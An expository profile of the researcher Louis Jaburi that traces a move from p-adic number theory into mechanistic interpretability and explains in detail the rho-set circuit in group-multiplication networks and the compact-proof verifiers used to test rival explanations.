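# Louis Jaburi: from number theory to AI interpretability research

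## From a doctorate in number theory to AI research

Louis Jaburi is a mathematician by training who studies how neural networks arrive at their answers. They received a PhD in number theory from Imperial College London in 2024, and in October of that year they and three co-authors released a paper on small networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group. (A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element; for example, the ways of reordering five cards form a group.) In later work, they study what counts as an explanation of a network and how to trace a language model's behaviour to the data it learned from. Nearly all of this research is joint, so the claims in each paper belong to all its co-authors unless individual contributions are specified.

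The field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a neural network runs by studying the numbers inside it. A network is a long chain of arithmetic, and training adjusts the constants in that chain, called weights, until the outputs are correct. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. Anyone with access can read the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network produces between an input and an answer, but a list of several million numbers explains very little by itself. For example, a network that adds hours on a twelve-hour clock without mistakes may have memorised a table of 144 sums, or it may have found a rule. Its answers are the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine its weights and activations to find out which method it uses.

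### Number theory at Imperial

According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, Louis Jaburi's doctoral advisers were the number theorists Ana Caraiani and George Boxer, and the thesis was titled *The p-adic geometry of the μ-ordinary locus; functions on the Emerton-Gee stack* (the entry misspells "Emerton"). Both subjects in the title rely on p-adic distance, which differs from the ordinary notion of distance.

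For a prime number p, two whole numbers are p-adically close when a high power of p divides their difference. With p = 5, 626 is very close to 1 because they differ by 625 = 5⁴, while 2 is far from 1. Filling the gaps between the fractions gives the real numbers under the usual distance and the p-adic numbers under this one. p-adic geometry is the study of shapes defined by equations over the p-adic numbers. Number theorists like it because it lets them handle divisibility by p, p², p³ and so on all at once.

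The term "ordinary" comes from the study of elliptic curves, cubic curves whose points can be added together. In characteristic p, where adding p copies of 1 gives 0, an elliptic curve has either p points P for which p copies of P sum to zero, or only one, the zero point. Curves with p such points are called ordinary, and up to isomorphism all but finitely many curves are ordinary. A similar count defines ordinary abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. In a space that parametrises abelian varieties, as many Shimura varieties do, the points that correspond to ordinary ones form the "ordinary locus". The locus matters because a p-adic modular form, one of the basic objects of the subject, is by definition a kind of function on the ordinary locus of the simplest such space, the modular curve.

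The ordinary locus of a Shimura variety is sometimes empty. According to *Analytic continuation on Shimura varieties with μ-ordinary locus* (2015), for a large class of these varieties it is nonempty only when p splits completely in the reflex field, a number field attached to the variety. This condition always holds for varieties built from symplectic groups, whose reflex field is the rational numbers, but it can fail for those built from unitary groups. The μ-ordinary locus then takes the place of the ordinary locus. It consists of the points that come as near to ordinary as the variety permits, and μ stands for the part of the variety's defining data that sets the limit. *Integral canonical models of exceptional Shimura varieties* (2024) proves, for the varieties it treats, that the μ-ordinary locus is open and dense, so that almost every point belongs to it, and that each of its points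 lifts out of characteristic p to a "special" point, one with unusually many symmetries. These theorems by other people give an idea of the background to the first half of the thesis.

The second half covers the same subject as a joint paper. Let K be a finite unramified extension of the p-adic numbers. Its Galois group consists of the symmetries of all solutions to polynomial equations over K that leave K fixed. Number theorists study this group through its representations, which write each symmetry as an invertible n × n matrix so that composing symmetries corresponds to multiplying matrices. Matthew Emerton and Toby Gee built a geometric space, called a stack, that parametrises these representations. Kansal (2025) connects this stack to the p-adic Langlands program, a largely conjectural correspondence between Galois representations and representations of matrix groups. The aim, according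 to *p-adic Langlands and the Emerton-Gee stack* in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, is to classify certain symmetries in number theory using geometric objects.

In characteristic p the stack falls into pieces, its irreducible components, and a Serre weight σ labels each one. Hjelle, Jaburi and colleagues (2023), in *Functions on Irreducible Components of the Emerton-Gee Stack*, work out all the functions on such a piece. When σ is sufficiently generic, the functions form the ring

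𝔽[x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, xₙ, xₙ⁻¹],

that is, polynomials in n variables over a finite field 𝔽, with division allowed by the last variable only. Emerton, Gee and Eugen Hellmann had already proved the case n = 2. The argument for general n closes in on the answer from above. Any function on the whole piece restricts to a function on an open part of it, so a well-chosen open part gives an upper bound. On the first part the authors choose, one may divide by every variable; on a larger part, only by xₙ. It then remains to show that every function still standing extends over the entire piece, and this takes most of a long appendix.

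The answer is interesting because the same ring appears on the other side of the conjectured dictionary, as an algebra of Hecke operators attached to σ. The dictionary predicts this match for certain weights. Hjelle and colleagues caution that two rings can be isomorphic without any meaningful map between them, and they only sketch how such a map should arise. The problem came from the mathematician Bao Le Hung, and a Royal Society grant supported Jaburi's part.

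### The move into interpretability

Jaburi's move to AI research appears in print in October 2024, with *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists Wilson Wu's affiliation as the University of Colorado Boulder and the other three authors, Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross, as "Independent". It was originally titled *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* and was published at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The doctorate is dated only by year, so it is unclear whether Jaburi finished the thesis or the paper first.

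Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did part of the research during MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. A MATS cohort now runs for twelve weeks in Berkeley, and selected scholars can stay on for six to twelve months in London. MATS lists Wu, Jaburi and Drori as fellows on the paper but doesn't give a cohort.

Although Jaburi is a number theorist, the statement of contributions at the end of the paper credits the group theory mainly to the other authors. Jaburi initiated the project, suggested experiments, and helped to write the paper and the replies to its reviewers. Wu led the engineering, ran most of the experiments, designed and ran the proofs of accuracy, and proved most of the theoretical results. Drori, whom the paper credits with a contribution equal to Jaburi's, did much to find the mechanism, predicting that certain vectors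 in the weights form a set whose members the group only rearranges, and noticing that two families of these vectors vary independently. Gross's advising included developing proof strategies.

Both halves of Jaburi's career involve representation theory. A representation is irreducible when it contains no smaller one. A Serre weight is an irreducible representation of a finite group of matrices, and Wu and colleagues explain their networks using the irreducible representations ("irreps") of finite groups, chiefly S5, the permutations of five objects. The two use different kinds of numbers in their matrices. The 2024 paper uses real numbers, over which every representation of a finite group breaks up into irreps. Serre weights are defined in characteristic p, where a representation can contain a smaller one that doesn't split off, and the theory is considerably harder. Neither paper gives the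 shared mathematics as a reason for the move.

Gross also links Jaburi to the next strand of the work. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed turning an explanation of a network into a compact proof, a guarantee about, for instance, its accuracy that takes less computation to check than running the network on every input. Jaburi is not among the paper's eight authors, but they and Ronak Mehta, another newcomer, appear on the team slide of *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a talk at the Topos Institute on 24 October 2024. By early February 2025 Jaburi had presented the method themselves at the online Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars. The announcement of that talk, Jaburi's *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, still describes them as an independent researcher. No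 post or comment on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, the web forums where much AI safety research first appears, can be confidently attributed to Jaburi.

### What counts as an explanation

In May 2025 Jaburi and Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, released two papers on the philosophy of mechanistic interpretability, partly funded by a grant from the Foresight Institute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions that an explanation must meet to belong to the field. It must explain the model itself rather than the surrounding system of prompts, tools and rules for picking the next word, which excludes reading a chatbot's written-out reasoning. It must be "ontic", meaning that the things it mentions exist in the network and are not just fictions useful for prediction. It must be causal-mechanistic,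 going step by step from input to output without gaps, which rules out correlations and statements of purpose, such as that the heart is for pumping blood. Finally, it must be falsifiable.

These conditions rest on a distinction between two ways an explanation can fit a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful, in the paper's term, to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs. The memorised clock table and the rule for adding hours agree on all 144 sums, so both pass the behavioural test, but they may not both pass the layer-by-layer test.

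Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the definition is partly a convention, since its restriction to models reflects how the field happened to grow. The restriction also has a drawback, because an account of one network may explain little about a system in which several networks interact or one runs inside a long loop of tools. They also hold that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why, because a safety guarantee requires more precision than crude steering does. This is slightly in tension with a standard of faithfulness that has a single target inside the network. The reader's purpose probably determines how much of the truth about the network an explanation should keep, but not what that truth is.

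Ayonrinde and Jaburi's riskier assumption is a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. If networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which humans could not understand even in translation, interpretability would stall. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and it is hard to test until someone defines the complexity classes, which they leave to others.

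Two earlier teams had explained the same network in incompatible ways, a problem the 2024 paper had already taken up. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), starts from the same problem. In it, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list virtues for choosing between rival explanations, including simplicity and the power to unify, and judge compact proofs a promising method by those criteria. Jaburi was on the compact-proofs team, so this is not an outsider's judgement. The paper also cites a further piece on compact proofs, then forthcoming, by Jaburi, Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Gross.

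Neither philosophy paper gives an affiliation for Jaburi. Jaburi's papers on training data list EleutherAI, a non-profit research group known for its openly released language models. *Concept Influence*, a project on the same subject, is dated 18 February 2026 on Jaburi's author page at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

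## How networks learn to multiply group elements

The networks in the 2024 paper learn the multiplication table of a finite group. Each network receives two elements, x and y, and must output their product xy. The group S5, which consists of the permutations of five objects, has 120 elements and therefore 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues trained their networks on a random sample 40% of that size and tested them on every pair. Networks on this task typically "grok", meaning they memorise the training pairs first and only much later begin to get unfamiliar pairs right. The late jump suggests that the weights have come to encode a general rule, but the two earlier teams disagreed about which rule it was.

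### Irreps, ρ-sets and cosets on a triangle

S3, the group of the six permutations of three objects, is small enough to show all the mathematics involved. The arrows b₁, b₂ and b₃ have length 1 and point from the origin to the corners of an equilateral triangle centered there. Each permutation of the corners corresponds to a movement of the plane. The three swaps are reflections, the two cycles are rotations by 120 degrees in opposite directions, and the identity moves nothing. Each movement has a 2 × 2 matrix ρ(g), and ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y), so the matrices form a representation. It is irreducible because no line through the origin stays in place under all six matrices.

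The three arrows are an example of a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of ρ permute. S5 has a similar four-dimensional irrep, the "standard" irrep, with a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors. Both groups also have a one-dimensional "sign" irrep, which sends a permutation to 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if odd.

A coset is the set formed by multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element of the group. For example, the two permutations in S3 that leave object 3 where it is form a subgroup, which splits S3 into three cosets of two elements each. Multiplying on one side sorts the permutations by where they send object 3, while multiplying on the other side sorts them by which object they send to position 3.

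The network itself comes down to three tables of numbers and a bias. For each hidden neuron i, the left embedding lᵢ gives a number for every x, the right embedding rᵢ gives one for every y, and the unembedding uᵢ gives one for every possible answer z. The score, or logit, of an answer is

score(z | x, y) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)],

and the answer with the highest score is the network's prediction. ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. It is the only step at which x and y interact. Without it, every score would be a number that depends on x plus a number that depends on y, and no sum of that kind gets a whole multiplication table right. An explanation of the network therefore has to say what the ReLU is doing.

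### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. On their account, the embeddings turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), and the hidden layer computes ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). The unembedding then scores each z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest at the identity. For the triangle, it is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation. The highest score therefore goes to z = xy, because xyz⁻¹ is then the identity.

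They had good evidence that irreps matter. In their main S5 network, the sign and standard irreps account for essentially all of both embeddings. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 7 use only the sign irrep, 119 use only the standard irrep and 2 never fire. The traces for these two irreps explain 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the remainder lowered the network's test loss.

The account's weak point is that Chughtai and colleagues explained how ReLU neurons multiply ρ(x) by ρ(y) only for one-dimensional irreps. Each entry of a product of two 4 × 4 matrices is a sum of four products, while a ReLU neuron only adds two numbers and sets negative results to zero. In the standard neurons, 11.3% of the variance lay in the directions that correspond to ρ(xy), against 39.6% for ρ(x) and 37.1% for ρ(y). Erasing the ρ(xy) part badly hurt the network's performance, so the network does rely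 on it.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on S5 and S6 and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that before the ReLU, nearly every neuron takes only a few values and is constant on each coset. In their worked example (where the left permutation acts first), the left embedding is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 according to whether x sends object 1 to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The right embedding is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 according to whether y sends 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to position 5. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when x sends 1 to the object that y sends to 5, which means the product sends 1 to 5. So if the neuron fires, the product does not send 1 to 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires when the first neuron's sum is negative. With neurons for all 25 combinations of a starting object and a destination, the network can find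 the product by elimination.

Stander and colleagues found no stored matrices for any irrep except sign, and they pointed out that S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, so the two accounts cannot be equivalent. Their own account also has gaps, as Wu and colleagues point out. Many choices of values cancel on the right coset, but some would also nearly cancel on wrong ones, so the network couldn't tell the cosets apart. The account doesn't explain why training finds good values. It specifies little about the unembedding beyond requiring it to be lower on the coset than off it, and it omits the bias.

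### The ρ-set circuit

Wu and colleagues started from the irreps and asked which combination of matrix entries each neuron uses. For the standard irrep of S5, an embedding could weight the 16 entries of ρ(x) in any way at all. In the trained networks, the 16 weights nearly always form a matrix of rank one, which means that two vectors determine them. The three tables also share their vectors. Up to scale, a neuron has the form

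l(x) = b·ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′,

where the dot is the ordinary dot product. The left embedding turns the vector a by ρ(x) and measures how far the result points along b. The right embedding turns b′ by ρ(y) and measures it against a, with a minus sign.

The remaining regularities concern how neurons relate to one another. When Wu and colleagues clustered the vectors b and b′ from all the neurons for one irrep, they found a few tight clusters, and the centres of the clusters formed a ρ-set B (sometimes several, each with its own circuit). Every pair (b, b′) from B had its own neuron, or several neurons whose contributions added up to the same total for each pair. The vector a was the same for all of them. Adding up the neurons gives

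score(z | x, y) = −Σ (b·ρ(z)b′) · ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′],

with the sum running over all pairs b, b′ in B.

This formula still looks as if it depends on x, y and z in a complicated way. A change of variables removes most of the complication. Let c = ρ(x)⁻¹b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. The matrices only permute B, so as b and b′ run through all pairs in B, c and c′ run through all pairs too, in a different order. The matrices also preserve dot products, so b·ρ(x)a = c·a. Substituting b = ρ(x)c and b′ = ρ(y)⁻¹c′ into the other factor turns b·ρ(z)b′ into c·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′. The result is

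score(z | x, y) = −Σ (c·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′) · ReLU[a·c − a·c′].

The ReLU factor no longer contains x or y, so it is a fixed weight for each pair. The inputs enter only through the group element x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Wu and colleagues call such a function bi-equivariant, meaning that multiplying x on the left by g, or y on the right by h, only relabels the answers accordingly. So if the correct answer gets the highest score for one pair of inputs, it does for all 14,400.

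The score is highest at the identity because of the minus sign and the ReLU. A pair with c = c′ has weight a·c − a·c = 0, so it contributes nothing to the score. At the identity, these pairs have the largest dot products and would otherwise have lowered the score the most.

### Working S3 by hand

The triangle shows this in numbers. Put b₂ at (0, 1), b₁ at (√3/2, −1/2) and b₃ at (−√3/2, −1/2), and take a = (2/√3, 0). Then a·b₁ = 1, a·b₂ = 0 and a·b₃ = −1. Of the nine pairs (c, c′), only three have a positive weight: (b₁, b₂) with 1 − 0 = 1, (b₁, b₃) with 1 − (−1) = 2, and (b₂, b₃) with 0 − (−1) = 1. Writing g for x⁻¹zy⁻¹, the score is

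−[1 × b₁·ρ(g)b₂ + 2 × b₁·ρ(g)b₃ + 1 × b₂·ρ(g)b₃].

The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. The six possible values of g then give:

| g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | b₁·ρ(g)b₂ | b₁·ρ(g)b₃ | b₂·ρ(g)b₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity (z is correct) | −½ | −½ | −½ | ½ + 1 + ½ = 2 |
| swap 1 and 2 | 1 | −½ | −½ | −1 + 1 + ½ = 0.5 |
| swap 2 and 3 | −½ | −½ | 1 | ½ + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
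| swap 1 and 3 | −½ | 1 | −½ | ½ − 2 + ½ = −1 |
| cycle 1→2→3→1 | −½ | 1 | −½ | ½ − 2 + ½ = −1 |
| cycle 1→3→2→1 | 1 | −½ | 1 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 |

For all 36 pairs of inputs, the correct answer scores 1.5 higher than the next-highest answer. Three of the nine neurons fire for each pair, and which three depends on x and y.

The table also shows why the method works for more than three objects. A pair adds half its weight to the score unless g carries c′ onto c, in which case it subtracts the whole weight. A pair has weight only if c has a greater height (its dot product with a) than c′, so g incurs a penalty whenever it moves an arrow to a greater height. Any permutation that changes the heights must move at least one arrow up, because the total height stays the same. The identity moves no arrows, so it incurs no penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that for the standard irrep of S5 the correct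 answer has the top score whatever a is. If two arrows have the same height, though, swapping them incurs no penalty, so a wrong answer ties with the correct one.

For the sign irrep, the networks use a method that needs only two neurons. One fires when x is even and y is odd, the other when x is odd and y is even, and the bias adds the sign of z. Together they give the product of the signs of x, y and z, which is 1 when z has the same sign as xy and −1 otherwise. This eliminates half of the 120 candidates for z.

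### How the circuit joins the two accounts

Wu and colleagues call a function f(g) = a·ρ(g)b a projected ρ-set when b is in a ρ-set and at least one group element besides the identity leaves b in place. Such a function is irrep-sparse, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, because it is a combination of the entries of a single irrep. It is also coset-concentrated, as Stander and colleagues observed, because elements that send b to the same vector give the same value and form a coset of the subgroup that leaves b in place.

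Neither irrep sparsity nor constancy on cosets is enough alone. On S3, the trace of ρ(g) is irrep-sparse, but it equals 2 only at the identity, so it isn't constant on any coset that contains the identity and another element. The function that is 1 when a permutation fixes object 3 and 0 otherwise is constant on cosets, but it isn't irrep-sparse. It equals 1/3 + (2/3) b₃·ρ(g)b₃, and the constant 1/3 belongs to a second irrep, the trivial one, which sends every element to 1.

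A function that is both coset-concentrated and irrep-sparse must be a projected ρ-set. In the proof, a coset-concentrated function is written using a larger representation that permutes the cosets, with one basis vector per coset. This representation is then split into irreps. Because the function is irrep-sparse, only one irrep contributes, and the projections of the basis vectors onto that irrep form the ρ-set. Both earlier teams had therefore described the individual embeddings correctly. The new explanation adds how a neuron's three tables depend on one another and how the neurons fit together, which neither property determines.

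The circuit also explains an earlier result. Stander and colleagues had found that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, and they took this as evidence that the network used cosets. But ReLU(t) is half of t plus half of |t|, and in the ρ-set circuit the t part cancels because the vectors of a ρ-set add up to zero. The replacement therefore doubles every gap between scores, which lowers the loss. Wu and colleagues saw the same improvement in networks that add numbers modulo 53, a group whose only subgroups are the trivial one and the group itself, so the effect cannot be a sign of cosets in particular.

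In Chughtai and colleagues' 50 training runs on S5, the networks learned the standard irrep much more often than the sign-standard irrep, though both have four dimensions. The sign-standard irrep multiplies the standard matrices of odd permutations by −1. An odd permutation therefore sends each of the standard irrep's five vectors to the negative of one of the five (its own, if the permutation leaves the corresponding object in place), so the smallest ρ-set has ten vectors instead of five. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, which makes 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the sign-standard. The six-dimensional irrep, whose smallest ρ-set has 20 vectors, would need 400, and none of the 50 runs learned it.

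Size probably doesn't fully explain how often networks learn an irrep. One of the five-dimensional irreps has a ρ-set of only six vectors and needs 36 neurons, yet Chughtai and colleagues report that networks learned it about as often as the sign-standard irrep.

### Later work on the same networks

The circuit fits permutation groups best, because their ρ-sets are small compared with the group. It fits cyclic groups, such as the hours on a clock, worst. For addition modulo a prime p, every nontrivial irrep permutes the p corners of a polygon, so having a neuron for every pair of corners would take p² neurons, or 2,809 for p = 53. Networks trained on that task appear to approximate an integral over angles instead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) explains modular addition using approximate cosets.

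A theorem by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, comes closest to confirming this account. They prove that for any finite group, training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). The neuron's three coefficient matrices become rank one and line up with each other as Wu and colleagues had measured. The proof needs a simplified setting, with squaring in place of the ReLU, the complete multiplication table as training data and a small initial output scale. It covers the form of individual neurons but doesn't show that the vectors settle into a finite ρ-set or that all neurons share the same a, so the evidence for those claims is still mainly Wu and colleagues' measurements.

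For commutative groups of odd order, the same theory implies that neurons cooperate differently. He and colleagues show that the neurons' phases spread evenly around a circle and their errors average out. The combined network gives 2 points to xy and 1 point each to x² and y², plus a constant. When x = y, these three are the same element, so the correct answer gets 4 points instead of 2. Its score therefore depends on the inputs, which is incompatible with bi-equivariance. This doesn't contradict the S5 results, which involve a different group and activation function, but it suggests that bi-equivariance is not a general feature of networks that learn groups.

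*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the task from two elements to a sequence of k elements. It finds that networks learn irreps one after another, and that a network with one hidden layer needs width exponential in k. Deeper networks can avoid this exponential width by multiplying a few elements at a time. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies an infinite group, where the task is to rewrite a string of symbols in a standard form.

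Nobody can yet predict in general which irreps a network will learn. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that the random initial weights might determine this, and He and colleagues prove a version of it for commutative groups. If the phases start aligned, the irrep with the largest initial coefficient comes to dominate. In their experiments on S4, larger irreps took up more of the neurons because they start with more of the initial weight. Wu and colleagues' ordering by ρ-set size suggests a different influence, the resources a complete circuit needs. That ordering concerns how many *runs* learn an irrep rather than how many neurons do, so both explanations could be right. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists the question as an open problem. The irreps learned vary between random seeds, and researchers still discover them only after training.

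## Testing the explanation with compact proofs

The matrix and coset accounts each fit the measurements of the team that proposed it. Wu and colleagues attribute the conflict between them to the way researchers across the field often judge interpretations by intuition, which can make two incompatible interpretations both look right. The ρ-set circuit would have had the same problem, so they also needed a way to compare rival accounts.

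They used compact proofs, a method from Gross and colleagues. It is based on the idea that a good understanding of a network should let someone check a guarantee of its accuracy with little computation. An explanation is graded on how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy and how much computation the check takes.

Some guarantees about a network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while declaring that the accuracy is at least 0% takes none and is vacuous. Running a perfect network on half the inputs guarantees 50% accuracy with half the computation. In Filan's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross treats the line through these points as the baseline and credits an explanation for beating it.

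### A first trial on small transformers

Gross and colleagues tried the idea on tiny versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each was trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. All 151 work in much the same way. The attention head, which controls how much each input number contributes to the output, gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and then copies what it attends to.

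The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Brute force runs all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A strategy that considers only sequences with at most three distinct numbers needs about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. Another strategy uses more of the explanation and needs 2²¹ operations, but guarantees only 70.2%. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, as a useful grade should be. They credit Jaburi in the acknowledgements with the text of one of the appendix proofs.

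### How the verifier works

For the group networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights, the group and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The explanation labels each neuron with its irrep, its ρ-set and its vectors. The verifier works in four steps.

1. It builds an idealised model from the labels, with weights that follow the ρ-set formulas exactly.
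2. It computes a lower bound on the idealised model's margin, the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest wrong score.
3. For each pair of inputs, it computes an upper bound on how far the real model's scores could stray from the idealised ones in the harmful direction. This distance is the largest possible change in any wrong score plus the amount by which the correct score falls.
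4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the distance. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

As an invented example, suppose the idealised model gives the correct answer a score of 18 and the best wrong answer 8. For one pair of inputs, the verifier finds that the real model's correct score is 17 and that no wrong score can differ from its idealised value by more than 4. The wrong scores are then at most 12, so the real model must be right, and the pair counts. For another pair, the correct score is 16 and the wrong scores may differ by up to 11. A wrong answer could then score 19, so the pair doesn't count. The real model may well answer this pair correctly, with a best wrong score of 9, but the verifier hasn't established this.

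The verifier must also be sound, meaning that its figure never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever explanation it receives. Otherwise, anyone could get a guarantee of 100% by writing that figure into the explanation. The verifier therefore checks the labels, for instance by confirming that the group's matrices permute the vectors of each ρ-set and that the vector a is the same throughout a circuit. The procedure that sorts neurons into ρ-sets is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times on each network and kept the labels with the highest guarantee. This was legitimate because soundness made every guarantee valid.

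### Where the saving comes from

Let m be the number of neurons and |G| the number of group elements. Scoring every possible answer for one pair takes about m|G| operations, and there are |G|² pairs, so brute force takes about m|G|³. For 128 neurons and the 120 elements of S5, that is 221 million operations. Naive versions of the verifier's second and third steps would each take as many operations as brute force. Wu and colleagues reduce each step to m|G|² or less, which is 1.8 million here.

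Because the idealised model is bi-equivariant, changing the inputs only relabels its scores. The margin is therefore the same for every input pair, so running the idealised model on one pair is enough to find it.

The real model has this symmetry only approximately, so the distance still varies from pair to pair. Here the saving comes from a standard inequality: the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Apart from the bias, a score is the dot product of the hidden layer's activations h(x, y) with the answer's unembedding weights u(z). Writing a tilde for the idealised versions, the error in any score is at most

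max‖u(z) − ũ(z)‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ + max‖ũ(z)‖ · ‖h(x, y) − h̃(x, y)‖ + the largest error in the bias,

where each maximum is over the answers z. The verifier computes the maxima once. After that, each pair requires only the lengths of two vectors with m entries, instead of 120 separate scores. The drawback is that the inequality allows for errors that all point in the most harmful direction, which they rarely do.

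### Results on S5

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and applied three verifiers to them. Brute force gave a mean accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. The ρ-set verifier guaranteed a mean accuracy of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds. The coset verifier guaranteed 0% for every network. Its idealised models had positive margins, but their distance from the real models was always larger than those margins. Because the coset account does not cover the bias, the team trained networks without one for this test, but the bounds were still vacuous. They describe no verifier for the matrix account, which does not explain the ReLU step.

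The ρ-set verifier was about three times as fast as brute force, although the formulas differ by a factor of 120. They leave out constant factors, which matter a lot in a network this small. The timing also excludes the work of finding the labels, because compact proofs measure only the computation needed for checking.

The guarantee was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and 0% for about half, so hardly any network was near the mean of 50.4%. The team examined the networks that failed and found two ways in which many of them depart from the ρ-set circuit.

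In some networks, the vector a differs from neuron to neuron, so the change of variables that removes x and y from the ReLU no longer works, and one run of the idealised model can't represent all the others. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training found a poor solution. Other networks lack neurons for some pairs (b, b′), so the sum over pairs is incomplete. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as networks that learn modular addition approximate an integral.

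The 55% of networks with neither deviation had a mean guarantee of 91.7%. They account for practically the whole overall mean (0.55 × 91.7 ≈ 50.4), so the guarantees for the deviating networks were near zero. The 91.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team identified the deviations by studying networks that had failed. The verifier also relies on the conditions that the deviating networks violate. The failures were still useful. The deviating networks are irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated like the others, and they answer practically every pair correctly, so a looser test might have counted them as explained.

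The method also produced nonvacuous bounds for the groups S4 (the permutations of four objects) and A5 (the even permutations of five). The deviations were more common in these groups, affecting 48% of the S4 networks and 78% of the A5 networks, mostly because pairs were missing.

Attempts to bound the loss, which also reflects a network's confidence, produced no meaningful bounds. If the correct answer is guaranteed to lead each of the 119 wrong ones by M, the loss on that input is at most −log(eᴹ / (119 + eᴹ)). A guaranteed lead of 5 is more than enough to show that the network answers correctly, but it only shows that the loss is below about 0.59, which is high for a network that has learned the task.

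### What a failed bound means

A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation because the verifier compares all the weights. If the explanation described a different method of getting the right answers, the idealised model built from it would usually have weights so far from the real model's that the distance exceeded the margin. The test therefore comes close to checking for the layer-by-layer faithfulness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for.

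A vacuous bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset verifier may have been stronger than necessary, and that translating an explanation into a proof is an informal step. They also favoured a rival account, and a more skilful translation might give a better bound. They proved that a stricter version of the coset account would guarantee perfect accuracy. Among other conditions, this version requires each neuron's unembedding to take a single value everywhere outside its coset, and the bias to be zero. The trained networks don't match these conditions closely. The 0% bound is therefore best read as an assessment of the coset account as published, including the details it leaves open.

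Stander and colleagues had supported their account with causal interventions, which alter part of a network and record what happens to its answers. Wu and colleagues repeated these on the networks that add numbers modulo 53, which can't be using cosets. The accuracies nevertheless moved in the same directions:

| Intervention | Addition modulo 53 | S5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 1% |
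| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 99.69% | 100% |
| Add random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 | 76.90% | 97.8% |

The interventions gave weak support because networks with different algorithms respond to them similarly. For example, swapping the embeddings ruins the performance of even the addition networks, for which the order of the inputs shouldn't matter, because the two embeddings contain different numbers. An intervention can refute an explanation that predicts the wrong result, but a correct prediction is weak evidence if rival explanations make the same one. Compact proofs can instead strongly support an explanation, so Wu and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

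Interventions also don't measure how much an explanation simplifies. Gross made this point to Filan about causal scrubbing, a method that randomises whatever is unimportant according to an explanation and checks whether the behaviour persists. An explanation that consists of the whole network passes this test perfectly. It would not count as a compact proof, because checking it would take as much computation as brute force.

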